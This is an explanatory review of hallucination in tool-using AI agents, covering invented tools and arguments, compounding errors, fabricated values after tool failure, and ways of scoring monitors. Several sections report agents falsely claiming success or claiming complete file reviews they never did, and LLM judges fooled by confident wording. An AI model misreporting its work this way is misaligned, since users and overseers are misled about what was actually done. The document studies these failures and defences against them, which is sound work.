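# Hallucinations in tool-using AI agents: how reliability differs between fields and how monitors are calibrated and tested

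## How a tool-using agent works and where hallucinations enter

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it calls outside software, reads the result, and repeats until it gives a final answer. A language model only produces text, but when software connects it to a hospital's records, a market data feed or a company's files, that text can trigger lookups and changes in those systems. Hallucination usually means content that a model presents as real or supported when it is not. In a chatbot, this is often a false fact or a citation to a nonexistent paper. In an agent, it can also be a call to a tool that does not exist, a patient number that nobody supplied, or a report of work that was never done. Two practical questions are whether agents hallucinate more in some fields than in others, and whether a monitor, meaning any check that flags likely hallucinations, can catch them.

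### The agent loop

Suppose a doctor asks an agent to check a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is low, to order replacement potassium. The patient is invented, but the type of task comes from *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), a simulated hospital record system with 300 tasks written by physicians. The target level is 3.5 mEq/L (milliequivalents per litre, a unit of concentration), and the agent should order 10 mEq of oral potassium for every 0.1 mEq/L below that.

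The harness, the software around the model, gives the model the request, the dosing rule and a list of tools with their arguments. The model first outputs a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (lab.search) and fills in its arguments, here the patient's record number and the code for serum potassium (2823-3). The harness sends this call to the record server and adds the response, 3.1 mEq/L drawn this morning, to the model's input. The model runs again on the longer input. The level is 0.4 below the goal, so the dose is 40 mEq, and the model outputs a second call, medicationrequest.create, with the patient, the drug and the dose. The server returns a confirmation. The model then runs a final time and, without calling a tool, writes to the doctor that the potassium was 3.1 and that it has ordered 40 mEq.

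The trajectory is the full record of the run, from the doctor's request through every call and response to the final answer. This one has two tool calls. Tasks in *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), where agents work through real consultation cases, take 27 tool calls on average. The agent never sees the whole chart, only what its queries return, and it has to infer the rest or query again.

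### Four places where invention enters

Hallucinations can enter when the model chooses a tool. It may call a function that this hospital does not have, such as potassium.protocol, or skip the lab search and place the order as if the potassium level were already known.

Next, the model fills in the tool's arguments. It may choose the right tool but make up the record number, or fill a required field with a plausible value because the request didn't give one. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office software tasks, calls this parameter hallucination. The term covers any identifier, name, timestamp or web address that the agent asserts as real although neither the user nor the trajectory supplied it.

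The model then has to read the response, and it can make errors here too. The server may return 3.1 and the model may continue with 2.1, or the search may return nothing and the model may make up a number. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), which covers legal agents, separates errors in calling a tool from misuse of a correct response, such as reading a case date of 2018 as 2008.

The last place a hallucination can enter is the final report, as when the server rejects an order but the agent tells the doctor that it went through. A report that a task is done is a false success if the state of the system contradicts it. The confirmation an agent receives can also be misleading. The MedAgentBench harness only checks that an order is well-formed before it returns a success message. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) points out that the test server does not save the change. An agent that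 reports "ordered" there has support for the claim, although no order exists.

The standard survey of the subject cuts the loop more finely. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, sort agent hallucinations into five types by the stage where they arise:

- Reasoning: the agent misunderstands the goal, or makes a plan that sounds plausible and does not hold up.
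- Execution: the agent picks a non-existent or irrelevant tool, or omits or fabricates its arguments.
- Perception: what the agent takes in differs from what is there.
- Memorization: the agent relies on stored information that is outdated, conflated or fabricated.
- Communication: agents that work together pass each other false messages.

Lin and colleagues trace these hallucinations to eighteen causes. Several concern tools directly, such as poor documentation, software that has changed since the model's training, and a failure to notice that no available tool can do the job. The potassium agent works alone and keeps no separate memory, so execution and perception hallucinations cover most of the errors it can make when calling tools and reading their results. Its false report at the end fits the scheme less well, because Lin and colleagues define execution hallucination as claiming to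 have completed something that did not happen, but their two subtypes cover only selecting and calling tools.

### Mistakes, inherited errors and lies

An agent can take a wrong action without inventing anything. If the model reads 3.1 correctly but orders 30 mEq instead of 40, it has made an arithmetic error. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treats hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong ones. Under its definition, an agent hallucinates if it clicks a button the page does not contain, but not if it merely navigates to the wrong page. Other benchmarks define hallucination much more broadly. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes incorrect calculations, and *LexAgentHallu* includes redundant calls and calls in the wrong order. Hallucination rates from these benchmarks therefore cannot be compared without accounting for what each one counted.

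An inherited error starts outside the model. For example, the laboratory attaches another patient's sample to this chart, the server returns 3.1, and the agent repeats that false number unchanged. Lin and colleagues describe agent hallucination as arising within the agent's own processing, which would exclude this case. But they also list faulty sensors among the causes of perception hallucination, which does not quite fit that description.

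*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) treats lying and hallucination as distinct things that people often conflate. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that departs from the model's own belief and is made so that the receiver will accept it as true. They establish the belief by asking the same question several times without pressure, then compare the answers with what the model states when it has a reason to mislead. An ordinary trajectory contains no such neutral questioning, so it doesn't establish what the model believed. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, give the example of a model that tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model might say this because it lacks the information, because it learned in training that agreement earns reward, or because it is pursuing a goal that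 the user's false belief would serve. A monitor can find the false report, but the remedy depends partly on why the model produced it, which takes a separate inquiry to determine.

### Grounded and true

Much of the disagreement over definitions comes from running two questions together. A claim is grounded if something in the trajectory supports it. Whether it is true in the world is another matter. Take the agent's statement that the patient's potassium is 3.1:

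| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | The search returned 3.1, and the level is 3.1 | The search returned 3.1 from another patient's sample |
| **Ungrounded** | The agent never ran the search, and 3.1 happens to be right | The agent never ran the search, and the level is 4.4 |

Everybody calls the bottom right cell hallucination and nobody objects to the top left. The other two are in dispute.

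The lucky guess at bottom left counts as a hallucination in the older tradition of research on automatic summaries, which treats any statement that the source document does not support as a fault, even if it is correct. *Agent-Diff*'s test for invented parameters also catches it, because the test checks only where the value came from. *AgentHallu* does not count it, because that benchmark marks a run as hallucinated when the final answer differs from the reference answer, and here the two match.

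The positions reverse for the top-right case, in which the agent faithfully repeats an error. *AgentHallu* counts this as a hallucination because its categories include the retrieval of factually incorrect context and even incorrect messages from the user. *HalluLens* (2025) does not, because it defines hallucination as inconsistency with the user's input or the training data and treats factual error separately.

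Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to settle this by requiring every evaluation to specify a reference world that fixes what is true, the part of that world the model can see, and a rule for conflicts between sources. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in the reference world. The swapped sample therefore produces a hallucination if the reference is the patient's blood, but not if it is the hospital chart. The definition makes the choice of reference explicit, but evaluators still have to make that choice. A claim that the reference cannot settle is classed as "unknown" rather than as a hallucination.

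Results depend on whether answers are judged for faithfulness or for factual correctness. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) define both criteria formally in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Under faithfulness, an answer is hallucinated if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under factual correctness, it is hallucinated only if some claim contradicts the reference or is a specific falsehood. They had people label 900 answers for factual correctness, then asked language models to label the same answers. For most pairings of labelling model and answering model, switching from faithfulness wording to factual-correctness wording brought the labels closer to the human ones and made the errors less skewed towards false alarms.

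Those were general-knowledge questions, where a true addition does no harm. A potassium level that the agent never looked up is different, because the habit that produced the right number for this patient will produce a wrong one for another. Grounding also matters for a practical reason: a monitor that reads only the trajectory can check whether the search returned 3.1, but not whether 3.1 is the patient's actual potassium level.

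### What changes when the output is an action

In one *MIRAGE-Bench* scenario, an agent has to message several colleagues about their passwords. It tries to switch from Mike Chen's chat to Mark Johnson's, but the switch fails. Although the screen still shows Mike's chat, the agent proceeds as if the switch had worked and sends Mark's password to Mike. Someone reading a chatbot's false statement has a chance to doubt it before acting on it, but here the agent acts on its own false assumption, so no one has that chance before the password leaks.

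Errors also carry forward. Suppose the potassium agent misreads 3.1 as 2.1. The rule then gives 140 mEq instead of 40, the agent orders 140, and its report tells the doctor that the level was 2.1 and the order was for 140. Each later step is correct given the misreading, and the report matches the order, so someone who compares only those two finds nothing wrong. Only the lab response, earlier in the trajectory, shows the error. In *AgentHallu*, Liu and colleagues define the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would turn the wrong result into the right one. Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026), engineers at Google, argue in *Beyond Fluency*, a position paper with no experiments, that fluent prose hides this kind of failure and that software should check each step before the next one runs.

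### The arithmetic of repeated steps

If each step has a chance p of error, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one error in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An average PhysicianBench task takes 27 tool calls. If each call is 99% reliable, about 24% of runs (1 − 0.99^27) contain an error. At 95% reliability, about 75% do. For 95% of runs to be free of errors, each call has to be right about 99.8% of the time.

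*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to make a more hopeful point, that a small gain in reliability per step can greatly increase the number of steps an agent completes. If the chance of error at each step is p, an agent can complete ln(s)/ln(1 − p) steps with a chance of success s. For an even chance, that is 69 steps at 99% reliability per step and 693 at 99.9%.

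Both calculations assume that the error rate stays constant, that steps are independent and that the agent never corrects itself. None of these assumptions holds in real runs. Sinha and colleagues had models do a trivial task, keeping a running sum of numbers from a list, and planted errors in the record of the models' earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at later turns. Models that reason at length before answering were mostly unaffected.

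Evidence from longer tasks also suggests that risk is uneven. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant failure rate per minute of human working time fitted agents' results on research-engineering tasks. Ord abandoned the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton showed that the rate fell over the course of a task for every model. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats the assumption that steps fail independently as a useful baseline rather than a law, because failures cluster and many runs either go well or fail completely. These studies count failures of every kind, so they are only indirect evidence about hallucination.

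When errors cluster in a few tasks, more runs should be error-free, even if the average error rate per step stays the same. If nine tasks in ten carry no risk and the tenth has a 10% chance of error at each step, the average is still 1% per step, but about 91% of 27-step runs have no errors, while almost every run of the hard task has at least one.

Later steps can also correct errors made in earlier ones. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) passed answers along chains of three models. A hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Those models only exchanged text. A misreading is harder to repair if the agent notices it after placing the 140 mEq order.

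### How to score a monitor

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 runs, of which 50 contain a hallucination. That 5% is the base rate.

| | Monitor flags the run | Monitor does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hallucinated runs** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Sound runs** | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Sensitivity is the share of hallucinations the monitor flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs without hallucinations that it flags, 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, 40 of 135, or about 30%.

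Many monitors give a score instead of a yes or no, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. AUROC evaluates the scores without a threshold, as the chance that a random hallucinated run scores above a random sound one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A score is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the runs it rates at 70% should contain a hallucination.

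Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If the same monitor is used in a field where 20% of runs contain a hallucination, and its sensitivity and false-alarm rate stay the same, its precision rises from 30% to 67%.

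## Wrong tools and invented arguments

A model writes a tool call one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training makes it more likely to write the names such tools usually have. Unless the harness restricts the output to names on the tool list, the model can write a common name that isn't on it. For example, the potassium agent might call get_lab_results when the hospital's function is named lab.search.

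Training a model to use tools can make this worse. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) point out that when a model practises on one fixed set of tools, reading the descriptions and remembering the names lead to the same calls and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour reading. They tested AgentLM-7B, a small model fine-tuned on records of agents' runs, on a simulated shopping website with two actions, search and click. Renaming the actions to find and press, with the task unchanged, cut its score from 78.9 to 5.5.

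### One tool in six configurations

Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured the same weakness in ordinary tool calling. They took about 1,000 requests from two public benchmarks, each with a list of at most ten tools, and varied how the list presented the correct tool while always leaving a valid solution. For example, the correct tool for a request for the euro-dollar rate on January 1, 2022, is currency_conversion.get_rate.

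| Configuration | Change in the example | Llama-3.1-8B errors | Qwen-3.5-9B errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 22.7% | 19.4% |
| Tool renamed | The name becomes fx_historical_lookup | 50.4% | 47.5% |
| Description reworded | It now speaks of a "mid-market reference rate" | 31.5% | 29.3% |
| Arguments renamed | "date" becomes "temporal_ref", and so on | 46.1%* | 43.4%* |
| All three changed | New name, description and arguments | 59.6%* | 56.8%* |
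| Distractors added | Similar tools join the list, such as get_rate_forecast | 38.0% | 36.0% |

The starred rates include calls with the wrong tool or wrong arguments, while the others include only calls with the wrong tool, so the two kinds are not comparable. Among calls to the right tool, renaming the arguments raised the share with faulty arguments from 12.4% to 26.8% for Llama and from 11.6% to 28.4% for Qwen.

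A wrong tool here can be one that does not exist or a real one that does the wrong job. For example, the currency list also contains currency_conversion.get_latest_rate, so a model that picks it by mistake has not invented a tool. *MIRAGE-Bench* would probably classify that as an ordinary mistake, but the published rates do not separate the two kinds of error.

Stronger models did much better on the standard tools, but the renaming still raised their error rates, from 3.9% to 19.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol, from 5.6% to 25.6% for GLM-5.2, from 4.9% to 26.7% for Kimi K3 and from 8.6% to 31.4% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. GPT-6.1 Sol's error rate rose fivefold, while Llama's roughly doubled. Qi and colleagues ran all four models with extended reasoning switched off, so an agent that reasons before calling a tool may do better.

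### Habits about tools

To measure which tool a model tends to call, Qi and colleagues removed the tool list and asked the model for a call ten times per request. They used the share of answers that named the most common tool as the strength of the tendency. Over 300 requests, this share averaged between 0.61 and 0.78 in six open models. They tested arguments similarly, by giving the model a tool's name without its schema (the specification of its arguments) and comparing the argument names it produced.

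They then gave each model either the tool it expected or an equivalent with a different name and a reworded description. With the expected tool, Llama-3.1-8B chose wrongly about 5% of the time, however strong the habit. With the substitute, its error rate rose from 18% in the fifth of requests where the habit was weakest to 79% in the fifth where it was strongest. The rate of invented argument names rose less steeply, from 8% to 35%. Errors in argument values rose only from 8% to 16%, so habit explains little about why a model fills in a wrong date or amount.

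Habit strength predicts which requests a model will get wrong, but not which models make the most errors. Mistral-7B had the weakest habits of the six models and the highest error rates under conflict, while Qwen-3.5-27B had the strongest habits and the lowest error rates.

The renaming rules deliberately avoided telling words, so fx_historical_lookup is both unfamiliar and less informative than the name it replaced. The loss of information could also account for some of the overall rise in errors, though it would not obviously make errors track the strength of the habit.

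Qi and colleagues also looked for the conflict inside the models. They used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to distinguish inputs that matched the model's habit from inputs that conflicted with it. For tool choice, the probes were right 87% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 86% on Qwen-3.5-9B. For argument names, they were right 79% and 77% of the time. Accuracy fell close to chance when the input did not include the tool list. Among the conflicting inputs, the tool-choice score separated wrong calls from right ones with an AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.81 for Qwen.

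A probe might only be detecting unfamiliar wording. To test this, the researchers replaced an expected name such as fetch_weather_info with a new but recognisable one, retrieve_weather_data, instead of the unrelated geo_obs_historical. Llama's average conflict score was 0.24 for expected names, 0.41 for recognisable ones and 0.81 for unrelated ones. Novelty therefore contributes to the score but is not the main signal. The control does not resolve the problem of opaque names, because the tool's function is also clear from the name retrieve_weather_data.

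### Why five fixes moved the errors elsewhere

Qi and colleagues next applied five existing remedies to the two small models. Three retrain the model: Relign teaches it to hold back when unsure, PALADIN trains it on runs with planted tool failures, and Gorilla trains it with retrieved documentation. The other two, LinSteer and PRISMS, adjust the model's activations as it runs, without changing its weights. All five had been tuned on standard tools, where they cut wrong tool choices by an average of 8.0 percentage points. Over the other five configurations, they increased wrong choices by a combined 13.5 points. With Gorilla, for example, Llama's error rate fell from 22.7% to 13.2% on the standard list but rose from 50.4% to 58.9% after the renaming.

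The researchers call this pattern hallucination escape, in which a fix lowers errors in some configurations but raises them in others, so the average does not fall. The average rose by only 0.2 to 2.0 points, and for PRISMS the rise was indistinguishable from zero. The average also gives each configuration equal weight, though no real workplace would use them equally. A user whose tools all have familiar names would keep most of the fix's benefit.

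The proposed cause is that the fixes strengthen the habits. When the researchers repeated the test without a tool list, they found that every fix had increased habit strength, and the fixes that increased it most also raised average errors most. The best evidence comes from an experiment on LinSteer, a fix that adds a fixed vector to the model's activations. After the researchers removed the part of the vector aligned with the habit, LinSteer kept 4.7 of its 7.6 points of improvement on standard tools, and average errors over the six configurations fell slightly below those of the untreated model. The experiment changed the suspected cause directly, but it covered only one fix on one model.

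Their own method, EscapeGuard, uses the probes to intervene only when the conflict score exceeds 0.6. It then increases the model's attention (the weight it gives to each part of its input) to the tool names and descriptions, and later to the chosen tool's schema. The boost grows with the score, and at 0.8 it multiplies the raw weight on those passages by about 2.5.

After the renaming, EscapeGuard cut the error rate from 50.4% to 8.6% for Llama and from 47.5% to 7.1% for Qwen. When no tool on the list fitted the request, Llama still called one in 41% of tasks, and EscapeGuard reduced this to 30%. It barely reduced wrong argument values. When a tool switched from Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, the model could attend to the new schema and still get the conversion wrong. The method needs access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed model can't use it. The tests covered single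 requests rather than long runs.

### Local names in specialised fields

Hospitals and banks often have their own function names, field names and codes, whereas the medical benchmarks use public standards. PhysicianBench, by Liu and colleagues, uses FHIR, the standard for exchanging health records, and LOINC codes for laboratory tests. The record tools in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) also follow FHIR naming. If models learned to call tools from such public names, these benchmarks resemble the standard configuration, and an agent that does well on them may do worse on a hospital's local tools. This is an inference, since none of these studies switched an agent from standard to local names in a hospital or bank. Liu and colleagues note that major record vendors support FHIR, so an agent connected through it would stay closer to the tested conditions.

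The nearest direct test comes from industry. In *The Semantic Training Gap*, Chethan (2026) gave Qwen3-32B a set of 72 questions about six simulated businesses, including a drug factory. When the tools accepted any text as an identifier, the model invented 31 of the 72 identifiers, including 6 of the 12 for the drug factory. In an earlier trial, an agent queried a bonding station as BOND-1, but the database listed it as S4. The query returned nothing, and the agent reported that the station's quality was excellent, although it had the most faults on the line that week.

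When the tools listed the permitted values, the agents stopped inventing them. Chethan acknowledges that free text is the weakest possible baseline and that a plain list would probably have removed most of the errors. A list is practical for six stations, the number in most of the simulated plants, but a hospital cannot put every patient number into a tool description.

Other evidence suggests that small changes of wording may do little harm. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) also tested Qwen3.5-9B, on 300 requests. Renaming arguments lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, rewording descriptions by 1.3, and adding one distracting tool by 4.7. The study did not rename the tools, so its results do not contradict the largest effect in Qi and colleagues' study. The two studies disagree about argument names, perhaps because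 "temporal_ref" is a stranger substitute for "date" than most. If so, the effect of local names would depend on how odd they are, which neither study measured in real hospital or bank software.

### Checking a call before it runs

A harness can check each call against the tool list and schema before forwarding it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues built a check that returns the specific errors to the model and asks for a corrected call. On 200 requests with altered tools, it raised accuracy from 58.0% to 80.5%. In a separate run, simply asking again brought accuracy to only 61.0%. The check cannot catch calls that are well formed but wrong, which accounted for 22 of the 85 failures on their other set of requests.

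In software work, a check can also compare the call with the state of the files. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often coding agents get that state wrong. They started from 80,036 public runs of SWE-agent, an agent that fixes reported bugs in Python projects, and kept at most one failed and one successful run per bug. That left 4,398 runs with 120,801 tool calls. They used automatic rules to find calls that had crashed or been rejected by the agent's editor. Two of the researchers then independently examined the files as they were just before each of these calls, and a third settled disagreements.

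Researchers confirmed 9,595 hallucinated tool calls, about 8% of all calls, in 44% of the runs. They counted a call if it relied on a false assumption about the agent's environment. About 43% involved missing files or wrong paths, and 42% involved Python packages or names that were unavailable. The definition is broad enough to include an agent opening a likely path just to check whether it exists. But the search started from error messages, so it missed wrong references that did not cause an error. The runs come from a 2024 dataset, and current agents may well make fewer such errors.

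To estimate the effect of these errors, Shan and colleagues traced 1,606 episodes in which they could identify what the agent had been trying to reach. In about 70% of them, the agent eventually made a correct call, after a median of 3 extra steps and 22,400 tokens. In the rest, it never retried.

Their tool, StateMirror, identifies the conditions a proposed call depends on and checks them without running the call. Suppose an agent writes a script that imports DVC from a package named dvc. StateMirror parses the code and derives two conditions, that the package exists and that it defines DVC. It then reads the project's files, finds the package but no definition of DVC, and warns the agent. If it cannot determine whether a condition holds, it lets the call through.

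StateMirror had a sensitivity of 72% and a precision of 94% on 2,508 labelled calls from failed runs of four coding agents. Of three language-model judges, the one with the best combined score reached 53% and 69%, and took a median of 18 seconds per call, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for StateMirror. More than half of the calls in this test were hallucinated, which raises precision, but the live results were similar, with 46 of 50 warnings issued for commands that then failed. Sensitivity fell to 53% on successful runs, where more of the errors depended on information available only when the code runs.

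Shan and colleagues also let StateMirror block faulty calls in 79 live runs. The agents finished 16% sooner and used 12% fewer tokens, but they solved 48 of the 79 tasks with or without StateMirror.

A hospital's harness could apply the same idea by checking that a patient number and a test code exist before it sends a query. This check would stop an invented number that matches no patient, but not one that belongs to another patient.

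## False reports after failed tools and unfinished work

Even a correct tool call can return nothing usable, for example when the server times out or sends back a record with the needed field blanked out. The agent should then tell the user it doesn't have the answer, but sometimes it gives one anyway, as Chethan's factory agent did when it reported excellent quality after its query returned no data. Agents also misreport their own work, for example by announcing a refund that never went through or claiming to have read files they never opened.

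### When a tool returns nothing usable

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the tool always fails. Each of the 1,024 items asks for one exact value, such as the balance of account ACCT-88213-K or a patient's latest haemoglobin, from one of 16 simulated business systems, including banking, flights and medical results. The agent has to call the system's tool, and every call, including any retry, returns the same unusable response. The accounts and patients are fictional, so the model cannot have learned the value in training.

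A larger model then labelled each answer. It counted an answer as dishonest if the agent gave a value without a warning, or if the agent declined but gave a false reason, such as saying it couldn't look up balances when its tool does that. The main analysis covers the 688 items where the tool's description includes the requested field, because on the others an agent can truthfully say that the tool doesn't provide the field.

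The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a typical system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), which told it to base its answer on the value from the tool. It answered dishonestly on 14.1% of items, and in all but one of these cases it gave a value without a warning. The rate depended heavily on how the tool failed:

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
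| Corrupted text, such as #Zx!! | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated or expired data | ok | 18.6% |
| A record without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Server error | error | 0% |
| Timeout | error | 0% |

Each type of failure had 86 items, so the 14.1% average gives every type equal weight, though no real workplace would have an equal mix of failures. The average for the six types with an "ok" status is 18.8%.

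The 45.3% covers more than made-up values. An agent that repeats the unusable text as the answer ("The current balance is #Zx!!") gets the same label as one that invents a balance of $4,182.30. The published rates combine these errors, although a customer would notice the first but not the second.

Sethi and colleagues attribute almost all the variation to whether the tool signals its failure, rather than to the field. Their margin of error runs from 8% to 21% when they treat each system as a unit, but would run from roughly 12% to 17% if the 688 items were independent. The wider range suggests that the systems also differed. But each system had only one tool and one style of question, so that difference may not be due to the subject matter.

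Many companies build agents on frameworks, which are ready-made harnesses with their own prompts. The researchers examined nine and found that none includes instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails. With the framework's own prompt, the dishonest rate was 12.1% for smolagents, 13.4% for LlamaIndex and 24.7% for CrewAI, although LlamaIndex and CrewAI ran in a simpler set-up. The rate was 10.2% even with a neutral prompt that didn't mention tool output.

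### A status line before the answer

The most effective remedy was a short addition to the prompt. Before answering, the model had to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", choosing FAILED whenever the tool did not return a usable value. This cut the dishonest rate from 14.1% to 0.87% (six of 688 items). Ninety-two items improved and one got worse.

Two other remedies told the model to check the tool's response but gave it no way to declare a failure. One replaced the instruction to rely on the tool and reduced the rate to 4.5%. The other kept that instruction, added a check, and reduced the rate to 6.5%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the original prompt needed to name an alternative to answering. A model told only to answer from the tool has no approved response when the tool returns nothing, and FAILED supplies one. Having the model commit to a status before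 it writes the answer may also help. But the added text also lists most of the failure types in the test, including nulls and redacted placeholders, so some of the gain may come from the list.

The status line also works as a monitor, because the harness can search for it. More than 99.6% of the answers marked FAILED were honest, while 46% to 49% of answers without the line contained invented values. The line was less effective when the researchers added it to the frameworks' own prompts. Answers were still dishonest on 5.8% of items with Smolagents and 3.6% with LlamaIndex. CrewAI's rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% on the eight systems the researchers had held back for testing.

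Every tool response in the test was unusable, so the results do not show how often the status line would make a model reject a good value. A hospital would need to know that false-alarm rate before adopting the status line. The tools were simulated, and most results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. Three other models also invented more values under the typical prompt than under the neutral one, but the researchers did not test the status line on them. The labelling model belongs to the same family as the model it graded, and one person checked its labels on only 30 answers.

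Since the model never answered dishonestly when the status was "error", a harness could convert silent failures into explicit errors before the model reads them. Sethi and colleagues propose this but have not tested it.

### Success claims that the system contradicts

False success is harder to spot from a single tool response because the claim concerns the whole task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures it using 9,876 public runs of agents from eight model families on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service at an airline, a shop and a telecom company. After each run, the benchmark compares the system's final state with the state a correct solution would leave, and marks the run as failed if they differ.

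Advani then searched the agent's closing message in each of the 1,730 failed runs. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" marked a false success, and phrases such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human marked an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. Human labels agreed with this method on 91.5% of a 200-message sample that excluded ambiguous messages.

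The published rates are shares of failed runs. As shares of all runs, they are much lower:

| Area | Runs | Failed runs | False successes, share of failures | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |

The paper's introduction gives 44% to 52% for airline and retail, but its counts support the narrower range shown here.

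These rates may include some true statements, because the system check covers the whole task while the phrase search picks up any claim of completion. If an agent cancels a booking correctly but refunds the wrong amount, the run fails, and the agent's accurate statement that the booking "has been cancelled" would count as a false success.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also operate the phone and see whether a fix worked. Advani suggests that this independent check discourages false claims, but presents this as a hypothesis because it rests on one area with 15 false successes. Different wording in telecom conversations probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, the false-success rate would be about 21%, less than half the airline rate. The tasks also differ in other ways, which matters for any comparison between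 fields.

The share of failures that were false successes varied as much between models as between areas. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers. In the runs that Advani inspected, Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasoned that the action should have worked and did not check whether it had.

A second benchmark, AppWorld, doesn't require a phrase search because its agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. They carry out personal tasks in simulated apps for shopping, payments and email. Advani used the two agent designs that sometimes reported failure. Of their 1,879 failed runs that ended with a status, 1,425 (75.8%) had reported success. About 71% of the designs' 2,014 success reports were therefore false, which is the more useful figure for someone deciding whether to believe such a report. The models were old ones such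 as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, and current agents complete far more tasks.

### Why judges missed the false claims

A common way to monitor agents is to have another language model, called a judge, read each run. Advani tested five judges with five kinds of prompt on about 300 tau2-bench runs. The best combination, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC of only 0.64. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better when it also received the task's exact requirements.

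The judges seem to have relied on confident wording. When Advani compared false successes with honest failures, the judges' AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30. Both groups had failed, so a judge that looked only at the outcome would have scored about 0.5. The judges tended to rate runs as failures when the agent admitted failing and as successes when it claimed success. On AppWorld, where the judges saw only a list of calls, the best AUROC was 0.54. Longer and more complex sequences looked like finished work, even if the agent had only read data.

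A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks it had not seen. Advani also reports that if a monitor flags 10% of runs, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge catches 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test but about 45% in the judge's. With that many false successes, even a perfect monitor that flagged 10% of runs could catch only about 22% of them. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so the gap between the classifier's 0.83 and the judge's 0.64 is a better measure of the classifier's advantage. Newer judges might narrow that gap, since the five tested include GPT-4o and o3-mini.

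### Reviews of files the agent never opened

Agents also overstate their work when no tool has failed and the task is feasible. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this with OverclaimBench in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. In each of its five tasks, an agent must review 100 to 519 files and report how it scoped the review. The tasks include a security audit of a billing service and a check of 240 mathematical proofs. Twelve models each did every task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. For the eight proprietary models, the researchers confirmed that the model could take in all of a task's files at once.

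To measure which files the agent had read, they identified the lines in each file that appear in no other file of the task. A file counted as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in the result of a tool call, whether the agent opened the file or found the line through a search. Seeing only the file's name did not count. This standard is generous because an agent that saw one line was treated as having touched the whole file. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's report with the list of files the agent had not touched.

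In 774 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. Its report was misleading in 622 of these (80.4%), or 55% of all runs. In 409 runs the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in 213 it did not mention that the review was incomplete. The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full.

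The researchers had planted between one and four defects in each task and recorded which lines an agent would need to read to find them. Agents reported 83% of the defects whose lines they had read and 2% of the others. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their users knew that something might be missing. In one infrastructure review, Claude Fable 5 claimed to have fully read about 100 files but had not opened 22 of them, including the one that showed a fraud alarm had been disabled.

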